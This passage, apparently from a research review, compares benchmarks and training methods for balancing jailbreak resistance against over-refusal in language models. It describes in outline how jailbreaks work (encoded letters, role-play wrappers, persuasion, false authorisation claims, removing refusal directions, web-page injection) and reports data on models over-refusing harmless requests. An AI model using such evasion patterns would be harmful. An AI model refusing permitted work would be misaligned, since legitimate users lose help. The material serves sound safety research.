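| Raises suspicion of both kinds of request | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Lowers suspicion of harmless requests only | 2.3% | 30.9% |

If the context changes refusal rates equally for harmless and harmful requests, it has the same effect as changing the threshold. The model uses the context to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones only in the last row. The competition study measured only over-refusal, and GAO measured only harmful compliance. The students' results could therefore come from a model that treats any claim of authorisation as a warning sign, and GAO's from one that accepts any such claim.

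Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, ran something close to this experiment on monitors, which are models that approve or reject the actions of other AI systems. The test included 40 risky actions that were acceptable only with real authorisation, and 16 safe actions. When a note marked the authorisation as unverified, three monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions but rejected between 47% and 100% of the safe ones. After other models summarised and shortened the notes, often dropping the warning, the same monitors rejected none of the safe actions but approved 57% to 81% of the risky ones.

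This looks much more like a change in threshold than better judgement. The monitors were fairly small open-weight models, and shortening the notes changed more than the warning, so the figures may not carry over to leading chatbots. Hu also told monitors to reject any unverified authorisation. Some models still approved risky actions, and others rejected legitimate ones.

To test chatbots properly, researchers would need three kinds of request: some that are harmless whatever the context, some that are acceptable only if the stated context is true, and some that are unacceptable even then. They would also need a neutral statement of similar length as a control, because even neutral wording greatly changed compliance in Meincke and colleagues' experiments. Sending each request several times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

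Evaluations should report the two error rates separately, because a weighted score can hide over-refusal. This can happen with the Safety Index's score and with the supplementary score in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which counts harm five times as heavily as unfinished work.

How much a developer should trust a claim depends on what share of the people making it are lying and how much harm each liar could do. Only real-world use can reveal that share, so even a perfect experiment of this kind couldn't establish how much to trust the claim.

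### Verified identity instead of the user's word

Analysts at the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, tested three chatbots in late 2025. In *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), they judge with moderate confidence that models are unlikely to become much safer while remaining fully useful for legitimate purposes. This is a forecast, not a measurement, and it is most plausible where honest and malicious users send the same text.

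One response is to ignore what users say about themselves. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content, including how much the answer would help attackers and defenders and how often legitimate users need it. A user's claim about their job then makes no difference, whether it is true or false, so the developer still has to choose one answer for everyone who asks.

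Verification adds evidence from outside the conversation. Campbell (2026) argues in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that authorisation should come from a system signal rather than the user's message. Some developers, including Anthropic, already run verified-access programmes. Hu's results suggest that the signal also needs protection as it passes between models, because a summary can make an unverified claim look like a fact.

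The earlier example of 1,000 senders shows why verification is attractive and how it can hurt people who can't get it. Suppose half of the 960 honest senders obtain a credential, and so does one of the 40 malicious ones. Only about 0.2% of the 481 people with credentials are malicious, so the model can safely be much more helpful to them. Among the other 519, the malicious share rises from 4% to 7.5%. A developer that responded by tightening the rules for unverified users would refuse more honest people than before. Wybitul's proposal avoids this by asking for proof only where the model would otherwise refuse, but the developer would have to avoid refusing more requests once proof was available.

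Employees of large companies could probably get credentials easily, while students, volunteers and independent researchers might struggle. The students in the competition had no employer to vouch for them as defenders, so the organisers would have had to do it. A company that applies for verified access in the middle of a break-in may have to wait for approval while the attack continues. If it switches to an unrestricted open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did, the original provider can no longer monitor how the company uses the answers.

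Verification also takes away some of users' privacy, especially as providers still have to monitor verified accounts for misuse. It can link a real name to questions about malware, drugs or disease, and anyone who gained access to the records could learn a great deal about a person's work or health. Some honest users would rather go without an answer. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this loss of privacy by proving a single fact, such as that someone is over 18, without revealing the underlying record. *πCreds* (2026) proposes using language models to extend such credentials to facts that are harder to check, such as expertise shown in a person's online records. A security worker might then prove relevant experience without giving a name, but the provider would find it harder to trace someone who misused an answer or to stop that person from returning under another account.

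## Models that refuse anything that looks like an attack

A model that treats claims of authorisation as a warning sign will refuse some honest users who make them. Many attacks put a harmful request inside a role-play, a form to fill in or text with altered letters. Training a model on such attacks may likewise teach it to refuse the format, even when the request inside is harmless.

A model that refuses every request in a format attackers use would have an attack success rate of zero for that format. XSTest and OR-Bench wouldn't reveal that it also refuses harmless requests in that format, because their harmless requests use ordinary wording. The model could therefore do well on both attack tests and over-refusal tests and still be unable to tell harmful from harmless requests in the formats attackers use.

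### Three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent every model 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, both plainly and rewritten as single-message attacks. They used twelve attacks but excluded one from the results because the automated judge had a problem with it. For most types of harm, an answer counted as unsafe if it gave usable help or treated the harmful act as acceptable.

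Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers under attack

A small gap doesn't mean a model is safe. A model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time in both conditions has a gap of zero, and so does one that never gives them. The gap also depends on how much room there is for an attack to raise the rate of unsafe answers. For violent crime, unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, while for sexual content they fell from 20.3% to 17.7%.

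The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of the larger models gave unsafe answers less often under attack than when asked plainly: Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the October 2025 version, none of 39 systems did better under attack. But the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judges, so the contrast is weak evidence that models have changed.

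Maple and colleagues leave several explanations open. The models may have recognised the harmful request inside each attack, or refused because of the format alone. They may have failed to understand some of the rewritten prompts, or the judge may have missed harmful content in disguised answers. General robustness is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% against it.

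The judge's errors make the gaps hard to interpret. On answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers in the main test even if every answer were safe, but it flagged only 11% and 19%. Its error rates must have been different in the main test, so we can't use the published rates to correct the results.

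The judge's errors may also differ between plain and attack prompts. A clear refusal is easy to score as safe, but the judge might wrongly score a careful answer to a plain harmful prompt as unsafe. A model that refused attack formats outright could then get a negative gap partly because the judge made fewer mistakes on its refusals than on its answers to plain prompts.

The choice of prompts may also have contributed. The researchers kept only prompts whose plain wording had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models, so rewriting them could make them less effective. This effect may be small, because the researchers then favoured prompts that most of the twelve models had handled safely.

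Harmless prompts in the same attack formats would help narrow down the explanations, but the benchmark has none. If Kimi K2.6 answered them, it would probably be recognising the harmful content in the others. If it refused them, it would be reacting to the format or failing to understand it. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals caused by the format separately in future. For now, they recommend reading the results alongside scores for general capability. Those scores would reveal a model that can't do anything useful, but they come from ordinary science and programming tasks, so they don't show whether a model refuses harmless prompts in attack formats.

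### Encoded requests with harmless content

In September 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on four small open-weight models (7 to 8 billion parameters) for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and sent each one both plainly and in an encoded form. The encoded form replaced some letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet and included a short template saying that the request was encoded.

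The researchers report a harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. This is the same measure as Youden's J in RefusalBench.

| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, encoded | Harm gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 |
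| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 |

A test with only harmful encoded requests would rank Llama first and Qwen and Mistral tied for last, but the harm gap puts Qwen first and Llama last. Such a test would also make the models look much more alike than they are. When requests are encoded, the difference between the models' refusal rates shrinks from 57 points to 8 on harmful requests but grows from 15 points to 69 on harmless ones.

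Mistral's results show how a model can seem to become safer under attack. It refused 38% of the harmful requests in plain form and 91% in encoded form, which would look like a negative resilience gap in a test without harmless requests. But encoding also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 63%, and its discrimination in the threshold model fell from about 2.0 to 1.0. The same thing could have happened with Gemma, DeepSeek or Kimi, but Mistral's results don't show that it did.

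Discrimination also fell for the other three models, from about 2.6 to 1.9 for Qwen, 2.6 to 1.5 for Tülu and 2.7 to roughly zero for Llama. The last figure is very uncertain because Llama answered only one encoded request of each kind.

The models could usually read the encoded text. In a separate check, they correctly restated 88% to 98% of the harmful requests and a similar share of the harmless ones. However, the judge also counted replies as refusals if they were irrelevant or only repeated the request. Two other models labeled a sample of answers and put 49% to 63% of the "refusals" in this group. Excluding the replies that only repeated the request barely changed the harm gaps for this encoding. The refusal rates therefore measure how often a model failed to help for any reason, including reasons other than caution.

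Zhang and colleagues also put ordinary, readable text inside the template. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests in each condition. Its figures come from a separate run, so some differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
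| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |

Most of Llama's wrong refusals were caused by the announcement that the text was encoded, even when it wasn't. The announcement didn't affect Qwen, which refused because of the letters themselves. Refusals also depended on the type of encoding. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so its refusals were still somewhat selective.

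Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers about attacks that transform a request, and only one gave an error rate for harmless requests transformed in the same way. In that paper, the rate reached 40% for one model.

The study also provides some evidence on the effects of training that reduces over-refusal. The developers of Tülu 3 released versions from three stages of its training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 16% when the requests were in plain text and from 79% to 48% when they were encoded. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell only from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance.

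Zhang and colleagues count this as a large improvement, because the harm gap for encoded requests rose from 20 to 46 points. In the threshold model, though, discrimination barely changed, from about 1.5 to 1.6, so a looser threshold could explain nearly all of the increase. When a model refuses almost everything, loosening its threshold raises the harm gap even if its judgement stays the same. The estimate of 1.5 depends on a single harmful request that the first version didn't refuse, so a real improvement is also possible. Either way, over-refusal in this format fell by 31 points, while harmful compliance rose by about 5.

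### A detector that reacted to the wrapper

Better training data can sometimes fix the problem without weakening the defence. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a detector that uses a model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. The defence then pushes the model towards refusing those prompts.

A detector for the open-weight model Falcon-Mamba-7B, trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, flagged 78% of harmless look-alike requests when they were wrapped in a jailbreak template. The researchers then added wrapped harmless prompts, labelled as harmless, to the training data. In the test, the retrained detector flagged none of the wrapped harmless prompts and still flagged all the harmful ones, wrapped or plain. Raising the threshold would normally have let some harmful prompts through, so the retrained detector seems to be better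 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Karne's classifier improved in a similar way after it was retrained on harmless requests with indirect wording.

The researchers repeated the check on four other models.

| Model | Wrapped harmless prompts flagged, before | Wrapped harmless prompts flagged, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
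| Zamba2, first detector | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2, second detector | 100% | 100% |

The two Zamba2 detectors read different parts of the model, and retraining fixed only one of them. So adding the right examples doesn't help a detector if the part of the model it reads responds to the wrapper in much the same way as to harmful content.

The Zamba2 results also show that an ordinary look-alike test can mislead. Before retraining, both detectors flagged every harmless prompt in a wrapper but none of 100 plain harmless prompts, and over-refusal stayed at 3% with the defence switched on. The defence cut attack success from 31.7% to 0% with one detector and 5% with the other, so without the wrapped prompts it would seem to have no downside. A plain test can catch cruder failures, such as that of an earlier version of the defence, which pushed Zamba2 towards refusal on every prompt. At one of the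 two sites, the model then refused 99% of plain harmless prompts.

The retrained Falcon-Mamba detector learned from XSTest prompts and still raises false alarms on others. Bosco and Srinivasan report a false alarm rate of 21% on the hard prompts in OR-Bench, which it had not seen in training. An unfamiliar wrapper could also cause a false alarm.

### Equal attack success with different discrimination

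The threshold model shows how much a test can miss if it includes no harmless requests in the attack format. In one example, two invented language models each refuse 2.3% of plain harmless requests and give harmful help with 6.7% of the harmful requests in one attack format.

| Invented model | Plain harmless requests refused | Attack success in the format | Harmless requests refused in the format | Threshold t in the format | Discrimination d in the format |
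|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 2.3% | 6.7% | 69.1% | −0.5 | 1 |

Models A and B would score the same on a look-alike test and on an attack test. They differ only in how often they refuse harmless requests in the attack format. For both models, an attack success rate of 6.7% means that t − d is −1.5. Model A's over-refusal rate in the format implies that t is 1.5, so d is 3. Model B's rate implies that t is −0.5, so d is 1.

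If B's developer raised its threshold until B refused only 6.7% of harmless requests in this format, the same as A, attack success against B would rise from 6.7% to 69.1%. B's developer therefore has to accept either many refusals of harmless requests or many successful attacks, while A has low rates of both. Published scores based on plain harmless requests would put the two models at the same point on the frontier.

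### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs harmless requests in every format it uses for attacks, on the same topics as the harmful ones. The matching in FORTRESS and the Artificial Analysis index doesn't ensure that the formats are the same. As with stated context, researchers should send each request both with and without the format. They can easily check whether a model is reacting to the template or to the encoding by putting the template around readable text.

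Researchers also need to check that each model can read the format. Mistral 7B couldn't read the bold mathematical letters, and the judge recorded a refusal for all 200 requests. Those refusals don't show whether the model can recognise harm. Some formats should be new to the model or detector, because good results on familiar ones may not carry over.

Refusing a whole format can be reasonable. Few honest people write English with letters from another alphabet, and Maple and colleagues suggest that blocking known attack formats may do little harm to useful work, which is plausible for encoded text. But in their benchmark, attacks using encoding tricks, direct commands to override the rules or small changes to the text produced unsafe answers only 12% to 15% of the time. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for wrappers and structured formats. Honest users often write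 fiction or ask for answers in a set structure, so a model that refused those formats would turn many of them away. Tests should report over-refusal separately for each format, and developers should give more weight to the formats that honest users need.

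## OpenAI's training on reasoning about rules and on safe answers

A model may refuse prompts in an attack's format because its training included labelled examples but not the rule behind the labels. OpenAI has introduced two training methods that bear on this problem. Deliberative alignment, announced in December 2024, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. Safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards a model for helping as much as it safely can. OpenAI reports that each method made its models safer and more helpful. The evidence is fairly strong for greater safety but much weaker for less over-refusal.

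### How deliberative alignment works

Earlier training methods used written safety rules only to produce labels, so the model had to work out the rules from many examples. Most models also had to answer immediately, even when a request was ambiguous. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes wrong refusals and successful attacks to these two problems.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests and the policy for the relevant type of harm, and the model writes reasoning that cites the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model, also given the policy, filters out the poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy and apply it.

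The last step is reinforcement learning. The model responds to more requests, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The judge, which is again given the policy, assigns the rewards. People write the policies but don't have to label example answers by hand.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, identifies the trick, applies the policy on wrongdoing and refuses. A model that reasons this way could in principle answer a harmless request encoded the same way, because its decision depends on the decoded content.

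### Attack resistance and over-refusal in the o-series

The system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024) compares OpenAI's first reasoning models with GPT-4o, an older model without this training. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI (2025) repeated some of these tests in the system card for o3-mini. The harmful requests in the table come from a set that OpenAI deliberately made difficult.

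| Model and system card | XSTest questions refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | 7.6% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview, December 2024 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, January 2025 | 12% | 20% |
| o1-mini, January 2025 | 5% | 7% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 12% | 10% |

From GPT-4o to o1, unsafe answers fell by more than two thirds, while over-refusal fell by 1.6 points, or about four of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. The drop in over-refusal is too small to mean much, because GPT-4o's rate differed by more than four points between the two cards. In the threshold model, discrimination rose from about 2.0 to 3.0, although the harmless and harmful requests came from different test sets.

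Over-refusal fell far more on requests that combined text and images, from 52% for GPT-4o to 4% for o1. Unsafe answers to these requests rose from 1% to 4%, but discrimination between harmful and harmless requests still improved, from about 2.3 to 3.5.

In the January card, OpenAI also used StrongREJECT to test the models under attack, scoring each one against the 10% of attack techniques that worked best on each request. GPT-4o scored 0.37, o1-mini 0.72 and o3-mini 0.73, where 1 is completely safe. Compared with GPT-4o, o3-mini resisted these attacks much better and showed no more over-refusal on XSTest, where both models refused the same share of questions.

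OpenAI also compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reports that its o1 models improved on the best available trade-off between resisting jailbreaks, measured by StrongREJECT, and answering harmless requests, measured by XSTest. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which followed the same StrongREJECT protocol, lists scores of 0.88 for o1, 0.79 for Claude 3.5 and 0.22 for GPT-4o. Anthropic's model therefore came fairly close to o1 on StrongREJECT with different training methods.

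These comparisons don't isolate deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. They also rely on known attacks, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed those attacks against models without this training. When Gray Swan invited the public to attack OpenAI's models in January 2025, the average success rate was 4.0% against GPT-4o, 3.7% against o1-mini, 3.6% against o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. Against people who could adapt their attacks, o1 kept a clear advantage over GPT-4o, while o3-mini's advantage almost disappeared.

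Part of o1's improvement may come from refusing more. OpenAI showed red teamers answers from several anonymous models side by side, and outside raters judged o1's answers safer than GPT-4o's about 82% of the time. But o1 refused 63.5% of the queries, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI notes that not all of the queries needed a refusal.

*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o on harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. In one harmless prompt, a supposed historian asks how schools stereotyped people with hidden disabilities. OpenAI's o1-preview responded safely to 85% of the disguised harmful prompts, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. However, it answered only 90% of the disguised harmless prompts, while GPT-4o answered all of them. XSTest missed this trade-off because it lacks harmless prompts in this style, and o1-preview over-refused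 less than GPT-4o on that test.

There is also some evidence on lies about purpose. *STAIR* (2025) reports StrongREJECT scores for two open-weight reasoning models before and after deliberative alignment.

| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Misrepresented purpose, before | Misrepresented purpose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenO1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

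The training helped at most about half as much when the user misrepresented the purpose of the request. That makes sense because a model can apply a rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer if the user gives it false facts. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that models generalise better when they learn from varied cases than from a fixed list of rules. Its method improved safety and also reduced over-refusal on XSTest.

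OpenAI reports that o1 and o3 both gave safe responses in 97% of cases on StrongREJECT, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between its models by the time o3 was released in 2025. The expert-written attacks in FORTRESS were harder, and the risk scores were 19 for o1 and 16 for o3.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to either comply or refuse, and the choice could depend on how a request was worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when it was blunter.

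Safe-completion training keeps the first stages of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response instead of two. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational details, or decline with a short explanation and alternatives.

The larger change is in the reward. One reward model scores an answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor and borderline violations in between. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores:

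r = h × s

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the request seeks advice on wrongdoing. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

The user's intent still matters to some extent. Both reward models take the user's request as input along with the answer, and the policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

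### One request, three responses

The fireworks request is a typical dual-use request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the method, notes that the user might be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. The scores below are invented to show how the reward works.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
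| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Full technical answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| General guidance and official sources | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A simple form of refusal training would reward the full answer if the trainers considered the request harmless and the refusal if they considered it harmful. It would never favour the safe partial answer, which gets the highest reward here.

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer that violates the policy can still earn a high reward during training. If the judge rated the full answer a minor violation, with a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.7, higher than the partial answer's. The method therefore depends on the judge grading severity accurately.

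GPT-5's reply to this request contained none of the figures the user wanted. The model explained why, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist and a circuit template without numbers. Yuan and colleagues present this as a success, but the reply would count as a full refusal under XSTest, and o3 would have given a licensed fireworks technician more help.

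### The controlled experiment and the comparison with o3

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what users experienced, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

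The tests used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive topics from real ChatGPT conversations, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. It then rated the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The table compares the models with safe-completion training with the others.

| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled | Helpfulness, controlled | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 | Severity of unsafe answers, both comparisons |
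|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher | Shift from moderate to low or negligible |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher | Shift from moderate to low or negligible |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher | Much higher | Fewer high, more low |

The best evidence for the method is the controlled comparison on dual-use prompts, in which only the training differed and both safety and helpfulness rose. The only setback was a slight fall in safety on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious.

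OpenAI also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point. Of o3's unsafe answers to these prompts, 42.7% had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

OpenAI's own models gave all of these grades. As a check, the company had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illegal activity, without showing them its policy.

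| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half from o3 to GPT-5. The reviewers used their own judgement, so the safety gains probably don't depend on OpenAI's definition of a safe answer.

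The helpfulness results are only weak evidence about over-refusal. In the controlled experiment, by far the largest gain was on malicious prompts, where even an ideal model wouldn't do what the user asked. A refusal that adds safety advice scores 2 instead of 1, so the average can rise without the model answering any more harmless requests. On harmless prompts, the gain was small. Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness, not the share of harmless prompts refused, so that gain could come from fewer refusals or from fuller answers.

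The averages also leave out unsafe answers, which hides a loss for honest experts. Suppose ten fireworks technicians ask for the same restricted details. A model with refusal training answers four of them in full, worth 4 points each, and refuses the other six, worth 1 point each. The grader marks the full answers as unsafe, so only the refusals count and the model's measured helpfulness is 1. A model with safe-completion training gives all ten general safety advice worth 2 points, so its measured helpfulness is 2. Counting every answer, however, the technicians' average falls from 2.2 to 2. Technicians who can't use general advice are much worse off, because the four who would have got what they needed no longer do.

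### Why a limit on content could blunt false context

Suppose a model that judges intent gives a full answer to 10% of people who ask a dual-use question, and to 60% of those who add that they are licensed technicians. Lying about being a technician then makes a user six times as likely to get a full answer. If the model instead judges what the answer would enable, the claim should make little difference, because the instructions are equally dangerous whatever the user says. Pleading or flattery should matter less for the same reason.

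The technician who tells the truth gains nothing from the claim either. Safe-completion training makes everyone less likely to get the full details and gives them a less dangerous answer instead. That answer would be enough for many students and worried parents, who need only general guidance, but not for a professional who already knows the general principles and needs the exact figures.

The protection is also incomplete. The judge receives the request, so a convincing story could affect how it scores an answer. A patient attacker could collect several answers that are each within the limits, as may have happened in the Government Accountability Office's covert test of ChatGPT.

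Yuan and colleagues recognise that attackers often use false pretexts, such as security research or coursework, but their experiments don't test the same request with and without one. Some of the ChatGPT prompts may have contained false pretexts or other attempts at persuasion, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately. The higher safety on dual-use prompts is consistent with the idea that limiting an answer's content helps when intent is unclear. To show that this limit also makes false context less effective, OpenAI would need to add the same false claim to requests for both models in its controlled experiment and compare how much their answers change.

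The tests also used fixed prompts rather than an opponent who could respond to a refusal. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) had models persuade other models to write essays on subjects such as creationism and Holocaust denial. It concludes that a single prompt is an inadequate test of refusal, and that a weak attacker makes a model look safer than it is.

### Later tests of GPT-5 and its successors

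Later tests show that persuasion can still work after GPT-5's training. In experiments by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was one of the three models that gave in more often to pressure. The experiments didn't include a version of it with refusal training, so we can't tell whether it would have done worse without safe-completion training.

The new method also left problems where the right answer depends on the person asking. The same sentence can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another who is in crisis, so a model needs to consider context as well as content. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, this work led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

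Limiting the content of answers also does little when the harm lies in an action. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) tested models that browse websites on a user's behalf. The web pages contained text meant to persuade the models to abandon their task. Between 74% and 90% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the five other models, so the weakness wasn't specific to OpenAI's training.

Over-refusal also persists. In *CyberDualEval*, GPT-6 Astra refused even the lower-risk requests for code proving that a software flaw is real. A classifier may have caused some of those refusals, and OpenAI has changed much else since GPT-5. But for a security worker who needs such code, the only options were still a full answer or none.

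## Changing the training of one open-weight model

OpenAI mostly tested deliberative alignment and safe completions by comparing new products with older ones, which differed in much more than their safety training. Researchers can run a more controlled test on an open-weight model by changing one part of its training and giving both versions the same requests. Several methods tested this way made models much harder to manipulate, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But a method that worked on one model often produced the familiar trade-off between resisting manipulation and answering harmless requests on another.

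### Why it helps to compare versions of one model

Two models can respond differently to attacks even if their developers made all the same choices. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 150 small models of one billion parameters each. The researchers used 25 sets of pretraining data, the general text a model learns from first. They pretrained three models separately on each set, then made two versions of each by running the same later training, including safety training, two separate times. They sent every final model 3,212 manipulated harmful requests, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

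Models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for models with different data. Repeating one run with the same starting weights and data order gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in computation build up over a long run.

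Products from different developers usually come from different pretraining runs, so some of the difference in how they respond to attacks is probably due to chance. Comparing versions of one model removes most of this variation.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied seven existing training defences to Llama 3 8B. All seven lowered average attack success, from 13.7% to between 2.6% and 11.3%, but also raised over-refusal, from 40.3% to between 41.8% and 89.8%.

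The researchers' own method gives less weight in training to harmful examples that resemble look-alike requests. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered attack success to 8.6% and over-refusal to 25.4%. On Mistral 7B, it cut attack success from 46.1% to 12.2% but raised over-refusal from 13.5% to 21.0%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it hardly changed either rate.

### Fail-closed alignment: several independent ways to refuse

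A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in this space, and removing that direction makes the model stop refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that six different attacks all weakened activity along this direction. Coalson and Hong call a model with this weakness "fail-open", because it complies when one part of its safety mechanism fails.

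Their training method gives the model several directions that can each produce a refusal. It repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found earlier, from the model's internal activity on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

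The second step replaces the internal activity h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far. The model can then no longer use those directions, so it has to learn another way to refuse.

Coalson and Hong tested five models with six attacks. Three of the attacks searched for prompts that worked on the defended model itself. Another, called PAP, rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. The over-refusal test used 50 XSTest questions, so each refusal adds two percentage points to the refusal rate.

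| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Persuasion only, before | Persuasion only, after | XSTest refused, before | XSTest refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 24% |
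| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 6% | 4% |
| Average | 28.4% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 20.4% |

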